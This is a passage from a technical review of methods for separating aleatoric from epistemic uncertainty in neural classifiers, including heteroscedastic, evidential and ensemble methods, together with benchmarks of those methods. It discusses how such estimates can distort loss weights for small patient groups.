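3. Average the *T* results to get one set of class probabilities.
4. In training, use minus the logarithm of the correct class's average probability as the loss.
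5. In use, repeat steps 1 to 3 with several dropout masks, and average the entropies of the results to get the aleatoric estimate.

The loss in step 4 is

−log [ (1/T) Σₜ softmax(f + σεₜ)_c ],

where *c* is the correct class. (The version printed in the paper lacks the minus sign.) Steps 2 and 3 are cheap, because they reuse a single pass through the network. Most of the cost comes from the dropout masks in step 5. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) runs the method in this nested way, with 30 masks per image.

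If a patient's score for sepsis exceeds the score for no sepsis by 4, the predicted probability of sepsis without noise is 0.98. The loss is 0.02 if the label is "sepsis" and 4.02 if it is not. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the difference between the scores lowers the average probability to 0.82 and changes the two losses to 0.20 and 1.71. If all such patients have sepsis, the noise raises the average loss from 0.02 to 0.20. If one in ten does not, the noise lowers the average loss from 0.42 to 0.35. Training therefore favours noise only where similar patients have conflicting labels.

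Kendall and Gal call this "learned loss attenuation", because contradictory labels have less influence on the rest of the network. In the example, a "no sepsis" label pulls the score gap down with a force of 0.98 without noise and about 0.33 with it. But a "sepsis" label pulls the gap up more strongly with noise, with a force of 0.07 instead of 0.02. The noise output of a classifier therefore does not act like a single loss weight, because it mainly weakens the surprising labels. When a network predicts a quantity instead, a high variance reduces the influence of every such case by the same factor.

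Even if the averaged probabilities are accurate, σ by itself does not measure label noise. The loss depends only on the average probability in step 3, and many combinations of score and noise give the same average. A gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 4 gives 0.82, and so does a gap of about 1.5 with no noise. A network could leave σ at zero everywhere and express all ambiguity through its scores, as an ordinary classifier does. How it divides ambiguity between σ and the scores depends on its architecture and on the course of training.

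The same problem affects one way of splitting the uncertainty in such a network. Valdenegro-Toro averages σ² over the dropout masks to get a data variance, and takes the variance of the scores across masks as a model variance. The method then runs the sampling step once with each variance, using the same average scores both times, and takes the entropy of each result as the estimate. Suppose the average scores for sepsis and no sepsis are equal and both have the same amount of noise. The average probability is then 0.5 regardless of the amount of noise, so both estimates are 0.693, even if one of the variances is zero. The two estimates are not independent, because both depend on the average scores.

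Kendall and Gal tested the noise output on tasks where the network classifies every pixel of an image. On street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 67.1% with neither method, 67.4% with the noise output, 67.2% with Monte Carlo dropout and 67.5% with both. On indoor scenes, the corresponding figures were 36.5%, 37.1%, 36.7% and 37.3%. The gains were small, but the noise output added almost no computing time. The aleatoric estimate was highest at object edges and for distant objects, where labels are plausibly ambiguous.

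Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty can rise on data unlike the training set. Kendall and Gal conclude that they do not, which was true when they estimated distances, but their own figures for classification contradict it. A network trained on street scenes had an average aleatoric entropy of 0.111 on other street scenes and 0.264 on indoor ones. Indoor scenes may really be more ambiguous, but a network that was never trained on them cannot reliably estimate their ambiguity. Valdenegro-Toro argues that a noise estimate is valid only within the range of the training data, because the network learned the noise from those data. For a group that the records barely cover, a high σ may therefore indicate unfamiliarity.

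Kendall and Gal also compared a network with only the noise output to one with only dropout. The two networks ranked pixels by uncertainty in much the same order. They suggest that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly compensates for the lack of the other. So a developer who adds a noise output but skips the dropout passes to save computation should expect the noise estimate to include some epistemic uncertainty.

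### Noise that varies between classes

An ordinary softmax classifier already contains a model of label noise. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) show this in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* by adding a random amount to each class's score and taking the class with the highest total as the label. If the random amounts are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, the probability that a class has the highest total is exactly its softmax probability. The ordinary classifier therefore assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every class in every image.

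That assumption works poorly for a photograph of a dog. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, contains about 100 dog breeds. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that human labellers often struggle to tell them apart. The same labellers would never confuse a dog with an elephant, though. Collier and colleagues therefore let the noise vary by class and image, as Kendall and Gal had, and also let the noise in one class depend on the noise in another. Networks with this kind of noise model are called heteroscedastic classifiers.

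On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over 1.2 million training images, an ordinary network classified 76.7% of images correctly, compared with 78.7% for a network with separate noise for each class and 79.3% for one with correlated noise. From the ordinary labels alone, the correlated-noise network learned a strong correlation between the noise in the scores for the Appenzeller and the Entlebucher, two very similar Swiss dogs. This correlation is better evidence than the accuracy figures that the noise output reflects real confusions, although it is a single chosen example.

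Modelling the correlations takes many parameters, because the network has to describe how every class's noise relates to every other's. With 21,843 classes, even a compressed description would have needed over 2.2 billion parameters, and the version that Collier and colleagues used needed 44.8 million. In *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023), Collier, Jenatton and colleagues later moved the noise to the network's internal features, just before the layer that computes the scores, so that the number of extra parameters no longer grows with the number of classes. In one comparison, the earlier method increased the number of parameters by 88% and precision by 1.4%, while the new one increased them by 8% and 2.4%. A two-class classifier doesn't have this problem, but it also has much less to gain from modelling correlations.

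Mucsányi and colleagues removed the random sampling. For a score with mean μ and variance σ², and the sigmoid function in place of the exponential in softmax, the average output is approximately

sigmoid( μ / √(1 + πσ²/8) ).

In the formula, more variance shrinks the score towards zero. Dividing each class's result by the total then gives the class probabilities. In one ImageNet test, the formula gave a calibration error of 0.010, compared with 0.015 from 1,000 random samples. It also saves time, but the saving is modest for a large network, where 1,000 samples add about 7% to the time of a pass, and larger for a small one. However, the method ignores correlations between classes, and modelling these had improved accuracy on ImageNet.

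Mucsányi and colleagues also treat the spread of the scores as epistemic uncertainty, whereas Kendall and Gal call it aleatoric. Mucsányi and colleagues are clearly right about some of the methods they tested, because the spread comes from uncertainty about the network's parameters. Kendall and Gal's reading seems better for a learned noise output, since nothing in the training makes σ shrink as the number of records grows. Because careful researchers can classify the spread either way, it is a weak basis for deciding whether a group's errors are fixable.

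### Evidential networks

An evidential network produces a second-order distribution in one pass. It outputs a positive number αₖ for each class *k* instead of a probability. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and they work roughly like counts of past cases. If α₀ is their total, the average probability of class *k* is αₖ/α₀, and a larger total means a narrower distribution.

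The entropy decomposition then needs no sampling. The aleatoric part is

Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function. When the αₖ are whole numbers, the bracket is just the sum 1/(αₖ + 1) + … + 1/α₀. The epistemic part is the rest of the total.

| α for sepsis and no sepsis | Average probability of sepsis | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
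| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.110 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.283 | 0.042 |

Values of 1 and 1 describe the learner in Wimmer and colleagues' example, which has seen no data, and values of 50 and 50 describe a learner that is nearly sure the probability is a half. The method is attractive because it takes only as much computation as a single ordinary prediction. But the network has to learn from single labels how wide the distribution should be.

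*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) proves that minimising the losses proposed for estimating epistemic uncertainty encourages the network to be overconfident or underconfident, and that the estimated uncertainty need not fall as the number of records grows. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to two broad types of loss.

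One type of loss scores every probability in the distribution and averages the scores. Suppose the true probability of sepsis is 0.5. A network whose distribution is a single point at 0.5 has an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.693. One whose distribution is uniform from 0 to 1 has an expected loss of 1, because the average includes the higher losses at probabilities far from 0.5. The best distribution under this loss is always a single point, whether the network has seen ten records or a million. The other type of loss averages the probabilities before scoring them. It depends only on the average, so it would be the same for 1 and 1 as for 50 and 50 in the table.

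Developers therefore add a regulariser, a term that penalises distributions for being too narrow. This prevents the collapse, but the regulariser then largely determines the width. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) derives the exact distribution that a regularised loss leads to. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the epistemic values may rank cases sensibly, but that their size has no fixed meaning.

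The 2022 proof covered only existing losses, so it left open the possibility that a better-designed loss could solve the problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, studied second-order losses in general and concluded that there seems to be none that rewards faithful epistemic uncertainty the way cross-entropy rewards faithful probabilities.

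These results concern epistemic uncertainty, but they matter for aleatoric uncertainty too. If the distribution collapses to a point, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, which is correct after unlimited data but wrong for a patient whose condition the network has barely seen. If a regulariser instead holds both values at 2, the aleatoric estimate stays at 0.583 when the true noise is 0.693, however many records there are.

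Some researchers accept the criticism of evidential learning but still use it. For example, *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, defends it as a useful heuristic. The paper's training procedure rewards spread-out distributions and stops early, before they collapse. This may be good enough for ranking cases, but it is harder to defend for a loss weight, because the size of the estimate matters there and would depend partly on when training stopped.

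### Labels from several annotators

With one label per patient, a network can only infer ambiguity by comparing patients. If several doctors label the same record, the spread of their answers measures it more directly. Soft-label training uses this by replacing the single correct class with the share qₖ of doctors who chose each class, and minimising

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ.

The loss is lowest when the network predicts the share of doctors who gave each answer, and this minimum equals the entropy of their answers. The entropy of the network's prediction is then the aleatoric estimate. Nothing else about the network has to change, and the main cost is the extra labels.

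The formula gives the same result as treating each doctor's answer as a separate case and averaging the losses, whereas training on the majority vote gives a different result. Suppose each doctor has a 60% chance of diagnosing sepsis from a certain set of features. The majority of five doctors will diagnose it 68% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel will nearly always do so. A network trained on the majority votes would therefore underestimate how ambiguous these cases are, and adding doctors would make this worse.

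A classifier can also have a separate output trained to predict the entropy of the annotators' answers, but small panels bias this entropy downward. If the true split is even, the entropy is 0.693, but a small panel will often agree by chance. The average entropy is about 0.58 with five annotators and 0.48 with three, and it is always zero with one. If one group's records had five annotators and another's had three, the first group would appear noisier even if both were equally ambiguous. Soft labels avoid this bias because the average share of annotators choosing each class is correct for a panel of any size.

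Whether disagreement is noise depends on why people disagree. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, give the example of a reviewer who calls a restaurant's food "interesting", which some annotators read as praise and others as neutral. That seems genuinely ambiguous, and asking more people would not settle it. The dog in the photograph, by contrast, has a definite breed, which a specialist might name at once. Its labels are noisy to the network because the annotators lack knowledge.

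Mukherjee and colleagues try to exclude the second kind by defining the true label distribution as the answers of infinitely many competent annotators. In practice they have to use the annotators in the dataset, which creates a serious fairness problem. If those annotators know one group's dialect or symptoms less well, they will disagree more about that group, and the estimate will include that disagreement as noise. A rule that gives noisy cases less weight would then reduce that group's influence. Better annotators could fix this, but collecting more data from the same ones would not help.

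### Separate outputs with separate targets

Most of these methods calculate both kinds of uncertainty from the same predictions. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that predicted class probabilities alone are not enough to separate the two, because different mixtures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can produce the same probabilities. Mukherjee's group instead proposes structural separation, which gives each kind its own parameters and training target.

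One design uses a language model with fixed parameters to turn a text into a list of features. Three small parts of the network take different combinations of those features as input. One makes the prediction, one estimates aleatoric uncertainty and is trained to match the entropy of the annotators' answers, and one estimates epistemic uncertainty and is trained to match the size of the prediction's error. The two uncertainty parts share no trainable parameters, so training one cannot directly change the other.

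The results for CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, look impressive at first. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two quantities put the cases in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The credal method in the table represents ignorance with a set of probability distributions.

| Method | Aleatoric with epistemic | Aleatoric with annotators' entropy | Epistemic with errors |
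|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Best credal method | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Structural separation, with penalty | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Structural separation, no penalty | 0.12 to 0.23 | about 0.36 | not given |

In networks trained with an additional penalty on the correlation between the two estimates, that correlation was 0.05 to 0.08 across five datasets, against 0.75 to 0.84 for the standard methods, with no loss of accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the penalty as optional. Without it, the correlation on CEBaB was still low, at 0.12 to 0.23 over 24 runs, but the aleatoric estimate followed the annotators' entropy slightly less well than a deep ensemble's did, even though it was trained to match that entropy. The penalty therefore seems to account for much of the method's benefit, but all 24 runs used the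 same random seed, so they need repeating with others.

The target for the epistemic part may explain why a penalty is useful. If annotators split evenly on a statement, a perfect network predicts 0.5, and the error is 0.5 whichever label the dataset records. The epistemic part therefore learns to give ambiguous cases a high value even when the network has nothing left to learn about them. Separate parameters do not prevent this, because the ambiguity is already in the target.

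For two of the datasets, the researchers measured each question's ambiguity from how often different answers occur in a large body of text. The aleatoric estimate correlated with this measure at 0.42 to 0.45, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for the other methods. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as an independent check, but elsewhere they describe the same measure as the training signal for those datasets, so it is unclear how independent it is. More convincing evidence comes from scoring how well each method ranks its answers from likely right to likely wrong, where 0.5 is chance. Between the clearest and most ambiguous questions, the standard methods' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.22, to little better than chance, while the score for structural separation fell by 0.11, from 0.76 to 0.65.

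The method needs labels from several annotators per case, or some other record of ambiguity. Most hospital and lending data have only one outcome per person, so the aleatoric part would have no training data.

### Adjusting the two parts after training

JUCAL, a method from Heiss and colleagues, corrects a trained ensemble with two constants. Temperature scaling has only one constant, so it raises or lowers all uncertainty together. It therefore cannot correct an ensemble that overestimates aleatoric uncertainty in familiar cases and underestimates epistemic uncertainty in unfamiliar ones.

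If fₘ is the list of raw scores from network *m*, and f̄ is the average over all the networks, JUCAL replaces each network's scores with

[(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ] / c₁.

JUCAL then applies softmax and averages the resulting probabilities as usual. The constant c₁ is a temperature, and raising it increases the aleatoric estimate. c₂ moves the networks' scores further apart if it is above 1 and closer together if below 1. JUCAL tries a grid of values for both constants and keeps the pair with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out cases.

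Suppose two networks both give sepsis a score 3 higher than no sepsis. Setting c₂ to 2 leaves the probability at 0.95, because there is no disagreement to enlarge. If the score gaps are instead 2 and 4, setting c₂ to 2 changes them to 1 and 5, and the average probability falls from 0.93 to 0.86. The constant c₂ thus mainly affects cases on which the networks disagree, which is how the held-out labels can determine both constants.

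The adjustment also changes the aleatoric estimate. In the second case, the epistemic part rises from 0.02 to 0.09, but the average entropy of the two predictions, which estimates the aleatoric part, also rises by about a third, from 0.23 to 0.31. Heiss and colleagues claim only that c₂ adjusts the epistemic part without disturbing the aleatoric part too much.

JUCAL was tested on six text datasets, each in full and cut to 10% of its size, with ensembles of 5 and 50 language models. It lowered cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. It also lowered the average size of prediction sets, which are built to include the right class almost every time, by up to 20%. On most datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling and took a tenth of the computation to run. The adjustment took a few minutes on an ordinary processor, while training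 the language models had taken 3,800 hours on graphics processors.

The two parts also behaved roughly as they should when the amount of data changed. With 50 networks, epistemic uncertainty was clearly lower on the full version of all six datasets than on the reduced version. With five networks, this held for five of the six. The aleatoric estimate usually did not fall systematically with more data. This is encouraging, but JUCAL chooses its constants by how well the combined probabilities predict labels, without testing whether the split is correct.

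Unlike structural separation, JUCAL needs only one label per case, so a hospital could apply it to an existing ensemble. However, Heiss and colleagues used fairly large held-out sets, and JUCAL applies the same two constants to every case. If group B makes up 2% of the held-out patients, group A's data will largely determine both constants and therefore how group B's noise estimate is adjusted.

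## Tests of whether the two estimates are separate

It is hard to test whether a method correctly separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because nobody can observe either quantity in real data. Some researchers use disagreement between annotators as a stand-in for true ambiguity. Others vary the noise or the number of records and check which estimate changes. One team generated the outcomes itself so that it knew the right answers.

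### Estimates that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* tested 19 methods, including ensembles, dropout, evidential networks and heteroscedastic classifiers. It used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images in ten classes, though one method was too unstable to run on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the researchers could apply the entropy decomposition to them. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

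Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks have also learned less about the ambiguous ones. To see how much this explains, the researchers replaced the models' aleatoric estimates with the entropy of human annotators' labels and correlated that with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45. This figure could be too low, because annotators' labels are an imprecise measure of ambiguity, or too high, because the epistemic estimates may themselves respond to ambiguity. Still, it is well below the correlation of 0.78 between the models' own aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

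The aleatoric estimates did not closely match annotators' disagreement either, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 for nearly all the methods. Even a perfect method would score below 1, by an unknown amount, because the many images on which annotators agreed completely are tied. The epistemic estimates did surprisingly well on the same test. The aleatoric estimates almost always did better than the epistemic ones at telling corrupted images from clean ones, which should depend on epistemic uncertainty.

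The Mahalanobis score and a plain network's uncertainty were much less correlated, at 0.15. The score measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each known class, and it had almost no relation to annotators' disagreement. The researchers consider such pairings a promising way to get separate estimates.

The pairing doesn't help much with aleatoric weighting, however, because a developer would use only the half that is supposed to measure ambiguity, and that half still rises on unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis score had been tuned on the same type and severity of corruption that it then had to detect, and it lost its advantage when the corruption was one level worse. At the two most severe levels, the plain network's own uncertainty detected the corrupted images better.

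### Changing one source at a time

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) require that each estimate follows its own source of uncertainty (consistency) and does not follow the other (orthogonality). Consistency alone is not enough, because total uncertainty responds to both sources and would pass. They add that a high correlation between the estimates does not prove that the split has failed, because two perfect estimates would also be correlated if the ambiguous cases in a dataset were the poorly learned ones.

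They test this with two experiments. In the first, they retrain a network on between 1% and 100% of the training data, keeping the classes in proportion. They make more passes over smaller datasets to keep the number of updates about the same. Label noise stays the same, so the aleatoric estimate should stay level while the epistemic one falls as data are added. In the second, they shuffle between 0% and 100% of the training labels in steps of 10%, which should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one level.

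Since the true uncertainties are unknown, the drop in accuracy in each experiment stands in for the source that the experimenters changed. Their uncertainty disentanglement error is

¼ ( |r(a, noise) − 1| + |r(e, data) − 1| + |r(a, data)| + |r(e, noise)| ),

where *a* and *e* are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and each *r* is the correlation between an estimate and the drop in accuracy in the noise or data experiment. A perfect split has an error of 0. A method that reported the same total uncertainty under both names would have an error of 0.5 whenever its correlations with the drop in accuracy were positive, because whatever it gained on the first two terms it would lose on the last two.

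De Jong and colleagues tested four ways of producing several predictions on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. The average error was between 0.36 and 0.46 with the entropy decomposition. With a learned noise output on the scores, it was between 0.51 and 0.73, which is worse than not splitting the uncertainty. That method's epistemic estimate rose almost exactly in step with the label noise.

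The next table shows the separate correlations for ensembles with the entropy decomposition. For ImageNet, the published result gives the size of the third correlation but not its sign.

| | Ideal | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate with label noise | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Epistemic estimate with lack of data | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
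| Aleatoric estimate with lack of data | 0 | −0.90 | 0.90 | ±0.95 |
| Epistemic estimate with label noise | 0 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Error | 0 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The ImageNet ensemble has the lowest error, and its epistemic estimate behaves almost perfectly. Its aleatoric estimate responds to noise as it should, but it also follows the amount of data almost as closely, which is the failure that matters for loss weights.

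These correlations measure how consistently an estimate changes with the amount of data, not how much it changes, so a tiny, steady drift would also give a correlation of 0.95. The ImageNet figures come from a single run with four dataset sizes and four noise levels, because each point required training three large networks. Flipout, a refinement of Bayes by Backprop, is a partial exception. Its aleatoric estimate was only weakly correlated with the amount of data on CIFAR-10 (0.13) and the wine data (0.12), but was strongly correlated with it on the other two datasets.

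The negative correlation in the from-scratch column means that the aleatoric estimate rose as the dataset grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had usually seen it fall. The length of training may explain the difference. In a small demonstration with two-dimensional data, de Jong and colleagues fixed the number of training passes, so networks with little data were also undertrained. Those networks learned an overly simple boundary between the classes and gave higher aleatoric estimates.

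### Pretrained networks

Many developers adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset to their own task. The two CIFAR-10 columns suggest that this pretraining makes the two estimates much less separate. The correlation between the epistemic estimate and label noise was 0.985 with pretraining, compared with 0.312 for training from scratch. The correlation between the aleatoric estimate and lack of data kept its size but changed sign, so with pretraining, less data meant a higher aleatoric estimate.

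A likely reason is that all members of the pretrained ensemble started from the same parameters. They hardly disagreed, so the epistemic estimates were very small, and uncertainty caused by a lack of data had to show up in the aleatoric estimates. But the ensembles also differed in size, with ten small networks in the from-scratch ensemble and three larger ones in the pretrained ensemble.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a similar effect while developing a way to divide epistemic uncertainty between classes. Their score for class *k* is

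Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ),

where μₖ is the average probability that the models give to the class and Var(pₖ) is the variance of that probability between models. The scores add up to approximately the mutual information. For two models that put the probability of sepsis at 0.95 and 0.55, the score is 0.027 for "sepsis" and 0.080 for "no sepsis". Their total of 0.107 is close to the exact value of 0.119. The approximation gets worse as the models disagree more. For 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 0.48 instead of 0.637.

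Dividing by μₖ prevents a rare class from getting a low score just because all its probabilities are close to zero. This is useful when the rare class is the dangerous one. Toure and Stephens used 39,970 retinal photographs to train and test a classifier for diabetic eye disease, and had it refer the most uncertain fifth of the test cases to a doctor. When they ranked cases by the scores for the serious grades, the classifier missed 30.2% of the serious cases it kept, compared with 33.9% when they ranked cases by mutual information. With Monte Carlo dropout, most of this advantage disappeared.

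To test the split, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. They then divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one, so a ratio of 0 means only the aleatoric estimate changed. Their main tests used low-rank Bayesian networks, which describe the uncertainty in their parameters in a compressed form. When these networks were trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10 or on pictures of clothing, the absolute value of the ratio was always below 0.05. Two other types of network trained from start to finish on the clothing pictures had average ratios of 0.06 to 0.11. With a frozen pretrained network and a low-rank Bayesian final part, the ratio on CIFAR-10 was between 0.74 and 1.97. This supports the finding about pretraining, although the architectures differed here too. The experiment changed only the labels,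 so it doesn't test whether the aleatoric estimate depends on the amount of data.

Toure and Stephens suggest that pretraining accounts for much of the correlation between the two estimates in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which used pretrained networks for ImageNet. But pretraining can't explain all of it, because the estimates were even more strongly correlated in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks, which de Jong and colleagues note were trained from scratch.

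### A test with known answers

Annotators and accuracy are both imperfect stand-ins for the truth. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoided both by generating the outcomes themselves in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the features of 13 real datasets, drew a random function from a known family to serve as the truth, and added noise of a known size. Because they knew the family, they could also work out which functions remained plausible given the training records.

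They define total uncertainty as posterior risk, which is the model's expected loss averaged over all the truths that are still plausible. With squared error, it is

average noise variance + variance of the plausible true values + (prediction − average plausible value)².

The first term is aleatoric, and the other two are epistemic. Suppose that, given the records, a patient's true blood pressure is equally likely to be 120 or 140, and single readings vary around the true value with a variance of 64. A network predicts 135. The aleatoric part is 64. The epistemic part is 125, which is the variance of the two plausible values (100) plus the squared difference between 135 and their average of 130 (25).

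The example shows why older definitions of epistemic uncertainty can mislead. If every network in an ensemble predicts 135, the networks don't disagree, so the ensemble's epistemic estimate is zero instead of 125. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the network's actual error, a network that predicted 140 when the truth was 140 would have none, even though the records were also consistent with 120.

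Wizgall and colleagues combined the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage to make 312 tasks. They ran 17 methods ten times on each task. The rank correlation with the true values was between 0.42 and 0.86 for aleatoric estimates and between 0.16 and 0.69 for epistemic ones. The two best methods both use Gaussian processes, which base their uncertainty estimates largely on how similar a case is to the training cases. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible values more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so the estimates tended to leave out the error in the methods' own predictions.

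The aleatoric and epistemic estimates were less entangled than the earlier benchmark implied. The true noise and the spread of plausible values had an average correlation of 0.42. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.36 for an ensemble of neural networks, slightly below the true figure, 0.50 for dropout, and 1.00 for one tree-based method. If the error in the model's prediction also counts as epistemic, most methods look more entangled, and the ensemble's correlation is 0.10 too high. A low correlation did not guarantee accurate estimates, since the methods that did best on correlation were not the ones that did best on accuracy.

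The study also casts doubt on the common shortcut of judging epistemic estimates by how well they detect unfamiliar cases. The researchers trained models on white wines and had them pick out red ones. Ranking the methods by their success at this gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well they estimated true epistemic uncertainty. But most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines, so they are easy to detect. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the two rankings largely stopped matching, and the ensembles overtook the two methods that had best estimated the true values.

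All 312 tasks are regression tasks, in which the model predicts a quantity. This probably makes the aleatoric results look better than they would for classifiers. A regression network can have separate outputs for the prediction and the noise, whereas with two classes the noise is *p*(1 − *p*), so any error in the predicted probability carries over to the noise estimate. Rank correlation also measures only the order of the estimates. A method could rank every case correctly and still estimate twice the true noise for one group of patients. A rule that divides by the estimate would then halve that group's weight.

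### When the epistemic part nearly vanishes

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, studied networks that label every pixel of a medical image. The images showed lung nodules, tumours behind the nose, or the part of the retina where the optic nerve enters. Four or five experts had outlined these structures in each image. They combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five options for epistemic uncertainty, including leaving it out, and the study tested the 19 combinations that made sense.

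Christensen and colleagues checked whether each estimate did better than the other at the task it should suit. For instance, the epistemic estimate should be better at spotting unfamiliar images, and the aleatoric estimate at predicting where the experts disagree. This held in most cases, and ensembles of ordinary networks did best overall. However, an estimate can do better at its own task while still responding to both sources of uncertainty, and Christensen and colleagues warn that their index does not directly measure dependence between the estimates.

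The small size of the epistemic estimates is more worrying. In every combination that modelled epistemic uncertainty, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, even on images that the researchers had distorted or that came from a different camera. The researchers call this epistemic collapse. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric estimate did not help.

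Christensen and colleagues cite earlier research that found the collapse gets worse as networks grow. One proposed explanation is that a large network already acts like an average of many smaller ones, so separately trained large networks make nearly the same predictions. Christensen and colleagues did not test the effect of size, since all their networks had about 16 or 17 million parameters. A low ratio could also be partly correct, because the experts did disagree about many outlines. But if large networks also make nearly the same predictions for kinds of patients who are scarce in the training data, those patients' data will look noisier than they are, as in Young's simulations.

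### Small groups

Suppose the data from two groups of patients, A and B, are equally noisy, but group B supplies only 5% of the records. A correct aleatoric estimate would be the same for both groups. If the estimate changes with the amount of data, group B may look noisier or cleaner than group A just because it has fewer records.

The effect on a group's weight depends on whether its estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the true entropy is 0.50 in both groups and the estimate for group A is correct. If the estimate for group B is 0.65, a rule that divides by the estimate gives group B 23% less weight than group A. The network then learns even less about a group it had already learned too little about. If the estimate is 0.40, group B gets 25% more weight. That might help the group, but only by accident, since the rule is supposed to respond to noise.

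De Jong and colleagues found that less data usually lowered the aleatoric estimate when networks started from scratch and trained for long enough, and raised it when they were pretrained or undertrained. A small group in a shared dataset is probably closer to the undertrained case. In the main experiments, smaller datasets got extra passes to make up for their size, but group B, which makes up 5% of the training examples, gets none. However, the network also learns about group B from group A, and a large network may memorise group B's few records, which would lower their aleatoric estimate. So the direction of the effect probably varies from one project to another.

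The evidence suggests more clearly that a group entirely missing from the training data will look noisy. De Jong and colleagues left one class out of training at a time and checked whether each estimate was higher for that class than for familiar ones. An aleatoric estimate should score no better than chance, which is 0.5, but for ensembles with the entropy decomposition it averaged 0.74, the same as the epistemic estimate.

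None of these five studies compared aleatoric estimates between demographic groups of different sizes, although others may have done so. Toure and Stephens came closest. They trained a network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients, then tested it on records of newborns, who were absent from its training data. Mutual information ranked a newborn as more uncertain than an intensive-care patient about 80% of the time. A score based only on the highest predicted probability, which many developers would read as a sign of ambiguity, ranked the newborn as more uncertain 69% of the time. Outcomes for newborns may be harder to predict from those features, so the result does not settle whether this score reflected noise in the data or the lack of newborns in training.

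Before using aleatoric weights, a hospital could test whether the aleatoric estimates depend on group size. It would train the same network three times, with all, half and a tenth of group B's records, and leave group A's records unchanged. It would then compare the aleatoric estimates for the same held-out patients from group B. Those patients are equally ambiguous each time, so any consistent change in the estimates would come from the number of training records from group B.

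## Noise, scarce data and model choice as causes of group differences

A classifier may make more mistakes on group B because the group's data is noisier, because the group has too few records, or because the type of model suits the other group better. Even a perfect estimate of group B's noise would therefore not be enough to explain the difference. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) showed how to divide a gap between groups among these three causes.

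### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine training the same type of classifier many times, each time on a fresh sample of records. Noise is the loss that remains even with the best possible prediction for each patient. Bias is the loss that arises because the classifiers' typical prediction differs from the best one. Variance is the loss that arises because individual classifiers differ from the typical one. The expected loss for group *a* is then

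L(a) = N(a) + B(a) + V(a),

and the gap between groups A and B is

| [N(A) − N(B)] + [B(A) − B(B)] + [V(A) − V(B)] |.

N(a) is the group's noise floor, the lowest loss any model could reach with the given features. B(a) + V(a) is its excess loss. (This is exact for squared error. For counts of wrong answers, Chen and colleagues add correction factors, because a random change to a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right.)

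Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.15 on group A and 0.27 on group B, made up as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Measure better or additional features |
| Bias | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Use a more flexible model |
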